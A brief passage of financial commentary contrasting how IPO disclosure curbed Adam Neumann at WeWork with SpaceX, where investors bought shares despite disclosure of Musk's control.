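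Disclosure stopped Neumann because WeWork needed investors' money and they could refuse to buy its shares. SpaceX disclosed just as plainly that Musk would control the company, and investors still bought $85 billion of its shares.
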